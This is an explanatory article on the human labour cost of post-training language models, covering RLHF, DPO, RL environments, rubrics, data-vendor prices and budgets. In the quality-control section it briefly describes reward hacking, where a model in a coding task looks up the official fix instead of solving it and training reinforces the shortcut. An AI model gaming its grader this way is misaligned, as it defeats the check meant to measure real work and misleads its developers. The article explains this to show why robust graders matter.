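# The human labour cost of post-training language models, and the economics of reliable assistants

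## What turns a pretrained model into an assistant?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability of every possible next token. Picking one, adding it to the sequence and repeating the step produces text or code. Developers first train the model only to predict the next token, using trillions of tokens from the web, books and code. This produces a pretrained model, which they turn into an assistant in a further phase called post-training. Much of post-training depends on people, who write example answers, judge which of two answers is better, write grading criteria and build practice tasks. The training costs that developers publish generally leave out the cost of this labour.

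A pretrained model often responds to a plain request with something other than an answer. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives a mild example in which two models receive an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

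In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described asking the company's GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might start discussing gravity, relativity and the Big Bang or, as Fortune (2022) reported of the same request, just write more phrases like the prompt. Leike explained that GPT-3 continues the request as if it appeared on a random webpage, where such a line could easily be part of a list of exercises.

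*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports similar failures. Asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 returned three more ideas for stories. Asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and chose none of them. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the problem, and they note that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time. GPT-3 therefore already had the ability to answer but did not reliably use it when asked.

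### Demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning

The classic remedy has three steps, and it begins with demonstrations. An annotator reads a prompt, works out what its writer wanted and composes a good answer. Developers then continue training the pretrained model on these pairs of prompt and answer, a step known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). As Lambert sets out, training drives down a quantity called the loss, which for one demonstration of $n$ tokens is

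$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(d_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(d_2 \mid x, d_1) - \dots - \log \pi_\theta(d_n \mid x, d_1, \dots, d_{n-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the tokens of the demonstration, each predicted from the prompt and the tokens before it. The full loss sums this quantity over all the demonstrations. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta(\ldots)$ is the probability that the model gives to the token the annotator actually wrote. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and 0.01 adds about 4.6. The objective is still next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but the text now consists of answers that people wrote as demonstrations.

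The next step needs comparisons, in which an annotator reads two or more of the model's answers to one prompt and marks the best. Lambert's *Preference Data* observes that both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some interfaces offer five or eight grades of preference, but developers commonly reduce these to a binary choice before training. The choice is purely relative, so it carries information even when both answers are wrong.

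Developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Its loss for one comparison is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)$$

where $m$ is the margin between the two scores, $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred, $y_l$ is the one the annotator rejected, and $r_\phi$ is the score from a reward model with weights $\phi$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the predicted probability that an annotator would prefer $y_w$. Statisticians call this assumption about choices the Bradley–Terry model. Because only the difference enters the formula, a score means nothing by itself.

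In the last step, reinforcement learning, people supply prompts and nothing else. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

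The first term is the average score, and the second penalises moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model after SFT. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities differ on the answers the assistant now writes, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the assistant could drift towards strange text for which the reward model's scores no longer match annotators' preferences.

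Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact mathematical solution, in which the best assistant's probability for an answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divided by a normalising term $Z(x)$. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

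$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But it is the same for both answers to one prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big), \qquad g_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

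The term $g_w$ is the log-probability of the preferred answer under the model being trained minus its log-probability under the frozen reference, and $g_l$ is the same difference for the rejected answer. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. DPO saves a good deal of computing and engineering but no human work, because it needs the same comparisons.

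### From an annotator's click to a changed model

For example, Lambert's lecture gives two answers to the Moon-landing request. Answer A describes the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing. Answer B describes for the child how people built a special rocket, walked around on the Moon and came home safely. An annotator clicks on B, which creates one record with the prompt as $x$, B as $y_w$ and A as $y_l$.

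In an invented example, an untrained reward model scores A at 0.8 and B at 0.2. B's score minus A's is −0.6, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers B is 0.35 and the loss is about 1.04. Training adjusts the weights to raise B's score and lower A's, in proportion to the error, which is 0.65 here. Once B leads by 1.5 points, the predicted probability is 0.82 and the error on the same record is only 0.18, so the adjustment is smaller.

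The assistant itself changes only later, during reinforcement learning, when it might be asked to explain volcanoes to a child. If many clicks like this one have trained the reward model to give high scores to plain words for young readers, a plain answer will score well and the update will make its tokens more probable, even though the annotator never read that answer. Reward models are economically attractive because they can use a limited number of human judgements to score any number of new answers.

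DPO trains the model directly on the record, without a separate reward model. At the start the model and its reference are identical, so $g_w$ and $g_l$ are both zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. The first update raises the probability of every token in B and lowers that of the tokens in A. If, after some training, the log-probability of B has risen by 2 and that of A has fallen by 3, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. The record now has less weight in the next update than it had in the first. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this declining weight can make the model degenerate.

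### InstructGPT

The founding case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in early 2022. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI, using a screening test that checked, among other things, whether candidates ranked answers as the researchers did. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for the contractors and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Many of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, who had been notified that their text might be used for training.

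| Training set | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | What annotators added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, for SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Comparisons, for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The demonstrations contain only about 600,000 tokens of human writing, roughly the length of four to five novels. They averaged 38 tokens on the contractors' own prompts and 88 on customers' prompts. Even this total overstates the effort, because the researchers built several training examples from a single instruction written by a contractor. Ranking also produced many comparisons in one sitting, since four ranked answers contain 6 pairs and nine contain 36. The reward model then scored 256,000 answers during reinforcement learning. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons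 judged by only one contractor each, although contractors agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time.

Training InstructGPT also took little computing. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. For the largest InstructGPT model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, which is about 1.6 percent of the pretraining figure. Ouyang and colleagues say that data collection and computing together cost a fraction of what GPT-3 cost, but they do not give a figure for the labour.

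For this money, OpenAI got an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights whose answers raters preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data showed about the same preference, which suggests that the model hadn't merely learned the tastes of those who had. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, the rate of invented facts fell from 41 percent with GPT-3 to 21 percent with InstructGPT.

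A model that raters prefer is not necessarily more reliable. The 1.3-billion-parameter model they preferred was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Tuning also lowered scores on several academic benchmarks. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax" and mostly recovered it by mixing pretraining text into the last step of tuning. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used too little computing and data to teach much that was new.

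### How the recipe changed up to 2026

The first change was that developers began to repeat preference training. According to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, Meta's Llama 2 went through five rounds in 2023 and Llama 3.1 went through six in 2024. Each round requires new comparisons, because judgements work best on answers from the current model or a closely related one, and answers from the previous round contain the mistakes of an earlier model. Developers therefore had to keep buying comparisons instead of buying them once. But models had begun to write better answers than annotators could on many hard tasks, so developers replaced human demonstrations with synthetic data, and comparisons became the main human contribution.

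Developers then began training models on tasks that a program can check. In mathematics, the program can compare the final answer with a known one, and in coding it can run tests. The result is the reward, so the method needs neither annotators to compare answers nor a reward model to imitate them. Tülu 3 named the method reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards in late 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek made it central to its R1 model in January 2025. People still have to find or write the problems, correct answers and tests beforehand. If the model is to act as an agent, they also have to build the RL environment, a simulated workplace with its files and tools. Lambert names prompts and tasks at the limit of what models can do as the other main use of human data today.

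Training on checkable tasks also made post-training runs expensive. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion weights, occupied 224 graphics processors for about 28 days, and that scores were still rising when the team had to stop. InstructGPT's figure of 1.6 percent therefore doesn't show how much compute post-training takes today. It is still unclear whether such long runs teach new abilities or only draw out ones the model already had.

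Much of what people want from an assistant has no answer key, and here developers have turned to rubrics, written criteria against which a grader model scores an attempt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional reward model, on the ground that it needs extensive human annotation, and has the model in training grade answers by rubric instead. It reports getting by with a minimal set of human annotations. Rubrics reduce the number of human judgements, then, but they create a new job. For *ARISE-RL* (2026), six specialists in travel planning and academic research wrote the criteria from a handbook that required each one to be a single verifiable assertion with an explicit condition for passing. Models can do part of this job as well. *Rubricon* trained a model on machine-written rubrics and then graded the result against rubrics written by experts, so that *Rubricon* (2026) still relied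 on human criteria as its measuring stick. (How far models can replace human judgement in general is a separate matter.)

The newest change is to train specialist models and merge them into one. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, explain that when mathematics, coding and agent work share one long run, improving one eventually makes another worse, whereas separate teams can train specialists in parallel. They trace the current method to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). A single student model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities, token by token, towards those of the specialist in the relevant field. *DeepSeek-V4* uses more than ten specialists as teachers in this way. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from an institute at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, trains five specialists and combines their weights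 directly, which takes minutes, before a final round of SFT.

Merging specialist models requires no annotators, but it doesn't reduce their work either. Each specialist needs its own tasks and its own way of scoring them, so more specialists presumably means more of both. SFT now uses far more text than people could write. The largest *K2-Horizon* model, for example, was trained on 330 billion SFT tokens.

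It is hard to establish how much human comparison remains in post-training, since the leading companies say little. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert thinks that human demonstrations have largely gone, that some human preference data probably remains, and that reward models are no longer the main target of training. Timbers is less sure that the field was right to move away from preferences, and suspects that some of the shift was due to fashion rather than evidence. Nvidia kept a traditional RLHF stage in its Nemotron 3 Super model and saw large gains from it.

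### Hidden labour cost

*K2-Horizon* reports that post-training its largest model took 13.3 days. The figure comes from the logs of the training runs and leaves out the gaps between stages, including time spent preparing data. It is a reasonable measure of machine time, but not of the full cost of making the assistant, because it omits any work people did before the runs started. Spending figures can also miss human labour. The six specialists who wrote the rubrics for *ARISE-RL* were colleagues who received no outside payment, and OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts behind InstructGPT's comparisons while using the product.

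The hidden labour cost of an assistant is the human work it depends on that published training costs do not count. This includes work by paid annotators, salaried experts and unpaid people. It also includes indirect work. For example, when developers train an assistant on an older model's answers, they rely on the thousands of human comparisons that shaped how the older model responds.

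## Where does human work enter, and what does a unit of it cost?

Developers mostly buy human work by the item. An item can be a ten-second click or a working copy of an office program that takes a team of engineers to build. Known prices run from about eight cents to about $300,000 per item. Most of these prices are estimates by research teams or figures that people in the trade gave to interviewers, and very few come from invoices.

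### What people produce

Researchers have timed comparisons more often than any other unit of human work. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators each judged 100 items in each of two datasets while software logged their activity. Excluding idle pauses, a judgement took 56 to 57 seconds on average. When the evaluators also explained their reasoning aloud, the total time per judgement rose to about six minutes.

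Annotation takes longer when the material is harder. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to compare two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. They presumably spent most of that time reading, because marking the passages they liked and disliked added only 36 seconds. Each disliked passage yielded another, machine-made training pair, so for little extra annotation time a buyer could get about ten pairs from one sitting instead of one.

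Writing a response usually takes longer than judging one, and a demonstration in medicine or law means hiring a doctor or a lawyer. A prompt costs nothing when a customer types it, as many of OpenAI's customers did for InstructGPT, but writing one that exposes the current model's weaknesses takes someone who knows both the field and the model. In adversarial tests, people try to lead the model into harmful answers, and persistence probably matters more than credentials for this work.

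Rubrics need specialists too, and they can be very long. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese business-news report on data vendors, some tasks have rubrics of forty or fifty criteria, and a few have more than a hundred. UniPat, one of the vendors, has a set of 3,213 cases from medicine, finance and law with about 22 criteria each, or some 70,000 in all. Rubrics get this long because a task can go wrong in so many ways. For example, a model that has to send an email may pick the wrong recipient or leave out the attachment, even if the screen shows "sent".

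The most elaborate items are RL environments and the tasks inside them. The fullest public account, written by Barber and Denain for the research institute Epoch AI, draws on the views of 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. Each task pairs a prompt with a grader. In a copy of Excel, for instance, the prompt might ask for a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the result with a reference solution. One such copy can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

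Software engineers build the environments. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that finance professionals, doctors and lawyers then devise the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify how to score an attempt. The engineering is harder than it looks because a model may take a route that nobody planned. Huxiu notes that a good environment must respond sensibly to such routes and undo every sent email and altered record before the next attempt.

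In coding, developers can avoid some of this work by taking tasks from what programmers have already done. Kourabi and Patel describe one such pipeline, SWE-rebench, which started from about 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share their projects. It kept a change only if at least one test failed before the change, every failing test passed after it, and no passing test broke. Together with some earlier filters, this left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty of the proposed changes. The programmers who wrote the fixes and tests were working on their own projects, so training budgets don't include their labour.

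Someone else then has to check the items. For *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions, annotators took ten minutes per question and validators another four. Checking added 40 percent to the annotation time, though the proportion may well be different for training data.

### One purchase from a data vendor

The process of buying comparisons is unusually opaque, but Lambert describes it in some detail, using the example of a smaller contract of about $500,000 with deliveries over six weeks. The Information, a technology news outlet, reports that individual teams or researchers often make their own deals with vendors, while at other companies, such as OpenAI, a central data team manages them.

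Finding a vendor can be difficult because the best ones have more demand than they can meet. They favour customers with large budgets or influential names, so a newcomer may have to wait. They often discount the first batches to win a customer. The default contract terms often forbid the buyer to release the results openly. Lambert adds that some vendors have delivered what they owed only after a customer threatened legal or financial action.

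The buyer and vendor next agree on written instructions, which set out the priorities and settle awkward cases in advance. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) gives some evidence that specific instructions help annotators agree. Five annotators assessed 500 model outputs. They agreed 63 percent of the time when asked a vague question, such as whether something was good medical advice, and 85 percent of the time when the question named the criteria, such as whether the answer recommended only drugs on an approved list and flagged the known dangers. This is a small study by a company that promotes written specifications, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

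In a stronger test, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on data from the same annotators working under three sets of conditions (*Skywork-Reward-V2*). The reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had notes on what to look for in each pair, and by 3.2 points under a full protocol that also let them use search engines and AI tools under strict rules. The same people can evidently produce data of very different value, depending on the guidance and tools the buyer gives them.

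The work also has to fit the vendor's schedule. For mathematics or coding, the developer must reserve annotators weeks ahead and can't easily postpone if the model isn't ready. Once work begins, the vendor delivers a batch every week. The first weeks are largely for calibration. The developer tries out the early batches, finds where annotators misread the instructions or where the instructions were poor, and asks for changes. Developers expect to discard a larger share of these batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

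Even in a small labelling project, calibration takes a noticeable share of the wages. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers hired people through the recruitment platform Prolific to label 5,000 TikTok comments. They paid £234 in wages, including £72 for a test and a pilot before the main work started.

The developer needs to be able to train on each batch as soon as it arrives. It also has to keep the current model running for annotators throughout the contract, because they should be comparing that model's answers. A team without a working training pipeline can't tell the vendor what to change, and it may spend the last weeks of the contract collecting comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks that millions of dollars' worth of purchased data probably never reaches a final model, and treats this as a normal cost of the business.

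### Why developers have to buy again

Comparisons become less useful with each new version of the model, so a developer can't buy them cheaply in a quiet month and use them a year later. Demonstrations stay useful for longer because they don't depend on an earlier assistant's output, so the developer has less need to rush to buy them.

Tasks become less useful for training as the model learns to do them. One person who spoke to Barber and Denain suggested that a developer might replace a task with a harder one once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time. In *Don't build an RL environment startup*, the blogger andersonbcdefg extends the argument to whole skills. Once models have a skill, they can cheaply produce unlimited examples of it themselves, so the value of any dataset or environment that teaches it falls towards zero.

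Huxiu reports that a developer may turn 100,000 purchased items into 300,000 by varying their form, and then have little reason to buy the same material again. Vendors therefore have to plan to cover new material, for example by moving from one branch of law to another.

Kourabi and Patel describe website replicas as one-time purchases that developers reuse for later models. This seems to contradict the blogger's view, but the two are compatible if the replica is considered separately from its tasks. A replica of Excel can stay useful for years, provided that the developer keeps paying experts to write harder tasks for it.

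### What each item costs

The cheapest item with a known price is a label on a TikTok comment, at 8.3 cents including the platform's fee. Liu and colleagues estimate that a comparison costs $0.10 to $0.70 and takes between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to annotate. Some of the researchers annotated without pay, and their work has no recorded cost.

*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates a cost of $1.30 to $1.55 per sample by dividing the wages paid in a 2022 red-teaming project, in which people tried to provoke bad answers, by the number of samples collected. The project reported paying its crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 samples, though the released dataset contains about 45,000. The estimate is a lower bound because the wage figure is a minimum and covers only the annotators' labour.

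Prices are far higher for records of real work and for RL tasks. Huxiu reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's behaviour in an AI product (about $140 to $430 at seven yuan to the dollar), and around 10,000 yuan if the record includes every operation in a piece of office work. Several people told Barber and Denain that an RL task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. An especially complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, but this is rare.

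| Item | Price | Source and date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on a short comment | $0.083 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, April 2026 | Measured |
| Comparison | $0.10–$0.70 | Liu and colleagues, 2025 | The team's own estimate |
| Red-teaming sample | $1.30–$1.55 | *Human or Synthetic?*, November 2026, from 2022 costs | Inferred from a total |
| Record of a user's behaviour | 1,000–3,000 yuan | Huxiu, November 2026 | Reported by people in the trade |
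| RL task | $200–$2,000 | Barber and Denain, early 2026 | Reported by several interviewees |
| Website replica | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel, January 2026 | Reported by industry analysts |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain, early 2026 | Reported by one interviewee |
| Exclusive rights to tasks or environments | 4–5 times the ordinary price | Barber and Denain, early 2026 | Reported by two interviewees |

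The price of a replica matters less if the developer can spread it over many tasks. With 300 tasks, a $20,000 replica of a website adds about $67 to the cost of each one. A $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,000, which may be as much as the task itself costs.

Exclusive work costs more because the vendor gives up the chance to sell it to other developers. A four- to fivefold price is about what the vendor would ask if it could otherwise have found four or five customers. In return, the buyer gets training material that its competitors don't have.

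### Working out a unit cost

Huxiu reports that vendors base their quotes largely on what an expert normally earns for similar work and how long the item takes. If one adds repeated judgements, overhead and rejected items, the cost is

$$\text{cost per usable item} = \frac{\text{hourly pay} \times \text{hours} \times \text{judgements per item} \times (1 + \text{overhead})}{\text{share kept}}$$

Overhead covers recruitment, management, software and the vendor's profit, and is expressed as a fraction of pay. The share kept is the proportion of items that pass the checks, and dividing by it spreads the cost of rejected items over the usable ones. All inputs in the two examples below are assumed.

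| | Comparison | Expert RL task | Task relative to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $20 | $150 | 7.5 times |
| Time per judgement | 5 minutes | 2 hours | 24 times |
| Judgements (or experts) per item | 3 | 2 | 0.67 times |
| Overhead | 50% | 50% | Same |
| Share kept | 80% | 70% | Raises cost 1.14 times |
| Cost per usable item | About $9.40 | About $1,290 | About 137 times |

Each judgement of a comparison takes five minutes, which costs $1.67 at $20 an hour. Three judgements cost $5, overhead raises this to $7.50, and rejecting a fifth of the work raises the cost per usable comparison to about $9.40. At that price, a $500,000 contract buys about 53,000 usable comparisons.

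Time affects cost the most, accounting for a factor of 24 in the gap between the two examples, compared with 7.5 for pay. It also varies widely, even among items of the same kind. If everything else in the comparison example stayed the same, the 57-second judgements in *PERSONAJUDGE* would cost about $1.80 each, and the 419-second judgements of long answers about $13.

Buyers can also badly misjudge how long a task will take. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) offered workers a fixed $1.45 for a survey of 20 two-way choices, which was expected to take ten minutes but took 26 on average. Because the price was fixed, the workers' effective pay fell from $8.70 an hour to $3.33. If they had been paid by the hour at the planned rate, the survey would have cost 2.6 times as much as planned.

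For a given kind of item, the number of judgements is what a buyer can most easily change. Cutting three judgements to one reduces the cost of the $9.40 comparison to about $3.10. If that judgement takes only 57 seconds, the cost falls to $0.59, which is within the range Liu and colleagues estimated. Their figures are therefore compatible with the $9.40, though they describe different products.

The benefit of the extra judgements depends on how often annotators are wrong. If one of the two answers really is better, and each annotator independently picks it with probability $q$, two annotators agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.84. A majority of three is then right with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$, or about 0.93, so tripling the labour cuts the error rate from 16 percent to 7 percent. When annotators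 disagree because their tastes differ, however, a majority vote only shows which taste is more common.

Overhead has less influence. Prolific's fee added a third to wages in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, so half is a reasonable guess for a vendor that also manages the work. With no overhead, the comparison would still cost $6.25. The share of items kept also matters little while it is high, since keeping every item would reduce the cost only to $7.50. But the cost rises quickly as that share falls, to almost $19 at 40 percent and $75 at 10 percent.

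The $1,290 task falls within the range interviewees gave, which is reassuring but doesn't confirm the inputs, because many other combinations would give a figure in that range. Running the formula backwards, from price to expert time, is more informative. At the same pay, overhead and share kept, a $200 task pays for only about 37 minutes of expert time, including any second opinion, and a $2,000 task pays for a little over six hours. The lower price may be enough to vary an existing task, but hardly enough to devise and check a difficult one from scratch.

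### Why quality control grows with scale

People who build environments told Barber and Denain that keeping quality up while producing more is their main bottleneck. One founder said that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. Another said the company's revenue was limited by how hard it was to make enough tasks of the required standard.

The grader is often the weak point, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well. If the machine running a coding task contains the project's later history, a model can look up the official fix instead of working it out, and training will make that shortcut more likely. Interviewees consistently named resistance to this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, as the most important mark of quality. Achieving that resistance takes many rounds of testing. Every new grader may have its own loophole,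 and a model that makes more attempts has more chances to find it.

Graders can also fail less dramatically, and human review doesn't always catch the faults. People had already screened the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but Huxiu reports that OpenAI found substantial faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems it audited.

The difficulty of a task needs checking as well. Common training algorithms compare several attempts at the same task, and if all of them fail or all succeed, there is nothing to learn from the comparison. For a model that passes with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ attempts include both a success and a failure is

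$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With a pass rate of 2 percent, eight attempts give a useful mix of successes and failures only 15 percent of the time, while 64 attempts do so 73 percent of the time. This helps explain why several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

A task with a pass rate of zero may be very hard or impossible, perhaps because a file is missing. To find out which, the vendor can pay another expert to solve it without seeing the answer, which adds a second person's hours to the cost. The practitioner seanzcai points out in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* that anyone can write a task that models fail. Buyers want tasks on which a model can improve with a plausible amount of training, and a task that it fails 200 times out of 200 is of no use for that. seanzcai also alleges that some vendors make their own tests artificially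 harder when models begin to do well on them, so that more data still seems necessary.

Annotators who earn a fixed price per item gain by finishing sooner, and a chatbot can produce a plausible judgement or rubric in seconds. If they secretly use one, the buyer pays human rates for a chatbot's output. One researcher told Barber and Denain that preventing this, and keeping contractors motivated, is the "grunt work" of the business. The bargaining survey included questions with obvious answers to catch people who weren't paying attention, but a chatbot would presumably pass that kind of check.

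A complete ban on AI tools isn't obviously the answer, because Liu and colleagues' annotators did their best work with such tools. Their protocol required annotators to check facts with a search engine and allowed them to have a model run code, but forbade them to leave the judgement to a model. To enforce rules like these, a supervisor has to find out how an annotator used a tool, which is harder than finding out whether they used one.

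A small team can manage much of this informally. Liu and colleagues had fewer than 20 trained annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week. A vendor with a large workforce needs people to check the annotators' work, and others to check those reviewers. seanzcai describes a chain in which operations staff review the contributors, engineers review the operations staff, and everyone reviews the final delivery. Buyers also test the data. According to Huxiu, model developers have begun to measure how much each purchase contributes to training, and they blacklist vendors whose data is poor.

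Buying more data does not make up for poor checking. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked comparisons to their starting set, the reward model barely improved. A faulty RL task also wastes the computing a developer uses on it. The vendor Mechanize puts the cost of that computing at about $2,400 per task, more than the price of most tasks.

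## How large is the whole bill beside the cost of computing?

Developers don't publish what they spend on human work in post-training, so outsiders estimate it from team sizes, data vendors' revenue and budgets reported in the press. Some conclude that human data costs about three times as much as computing, and others that it costs only a small fraction as much. They disagree mostly because they count different things as computing.

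### Estimates for whole models

In Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025*, Lambert estimates the cost of post-training for three generations of Meta's Llama models. The first, in early 2023, cost well under $1 million because Meta did only SFT. Llama 2 cost about $10 million to $20 million later that year, and Llama 3.1 cost over $50 million in 2024. Lambert based these figures mainly on staff numbers and data costs, and notes that computing would raise them.

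Comparisons alone could account for the whole Llama 2 estimate. Meta used 1.4 million of them, and Lambert puts the price of each at $5 to $20, which gives $7 million to $28 million. Llama 3.1 used a similar number but had a post-training team of about 200 people. If its comparisons cost the same, they leave at least $22 million to $43 million of the Llama 3.1 estimate of at least $50 million, or roughly $110,000 to $215,000 per team member. That is probably less than a year's pay for an AI researcher, which fits Lambert's remark that the true total could be much higher.

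Staff can be a large expense even when a developer buys no annotation. Lambert estimates that Tülu 3 cost the Allen Institute for AI more than $1 million to build, although the institute paid for no human data.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) looked at salaries more systematically in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, which breaks down the development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3), GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research staff, including their equity in the company, accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost, hardware for 47 to 67 percent, and energy for the remaining 2 to 6 percent. Staff therefore cost between 0.4 and about 1 times as much as computing. The staff share covers people who worked on pretraining as well as post-training, and the breakdown has no line for purchased human data.

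Lambert estimates that post-training can take 40 percent or more of the total computing for models like OpenAI's o1, which reason at length before answering. A rising post-training bill is therefore no longer good evidence, by itself, that labour costs are rising.

### Reported budgets and vendor revenue

Anthropic considered spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in a year, according to a September 2025 report in The Information that Barber and Denain cite. It may have spent more or less.

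OpenAI reportedly planned to spend less. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, the company expected to spend $500 million on training data "this year", falling to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. This forecast is out of date. It included an estimate of about $4 billion for OpenAI's 2025 revenue, but the actual figure was about $13 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). "Training data" may also include the cost of licensing published text, which involves no annotation.

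Vendors' revenue is a useful check on such plans because it shows what developers actually bought. Mercor, a data vendor founded in 2023, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 percent of it, $559 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind assistants. The article lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the top customers. Model makers therefore paid a single vendor more in six months than OpenAI once planned to spend on data in a year. Gross revenue includes the money Mercor passes on to its contractors, so it is a fair measure of what buyers pay.

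Mercor's sales were still rising in June, when they were running at $2 billion a year, and the company expected them to reach $2.8 billion a year by December, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same documents. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

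These numbers are only a rough measure of training costs. Mercor also sells evaluations, which test how well a model does a job, and Foody says it is pushing to sell evaluation and training data to ordinary companies. Mercor expects model makers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. It may also have grown partly by taking business from rivals such as Scale AI and Surge AI, in which case the whole market grew more slowly than Mercor did.

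### Final training runs and all research computing

The best-known claim that labour costs more than computing comes from Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They added up the estimated 2024 revenue of major data vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. They also estimated the cost of computing for the final training runs of leading models released that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. The vendors' revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost.

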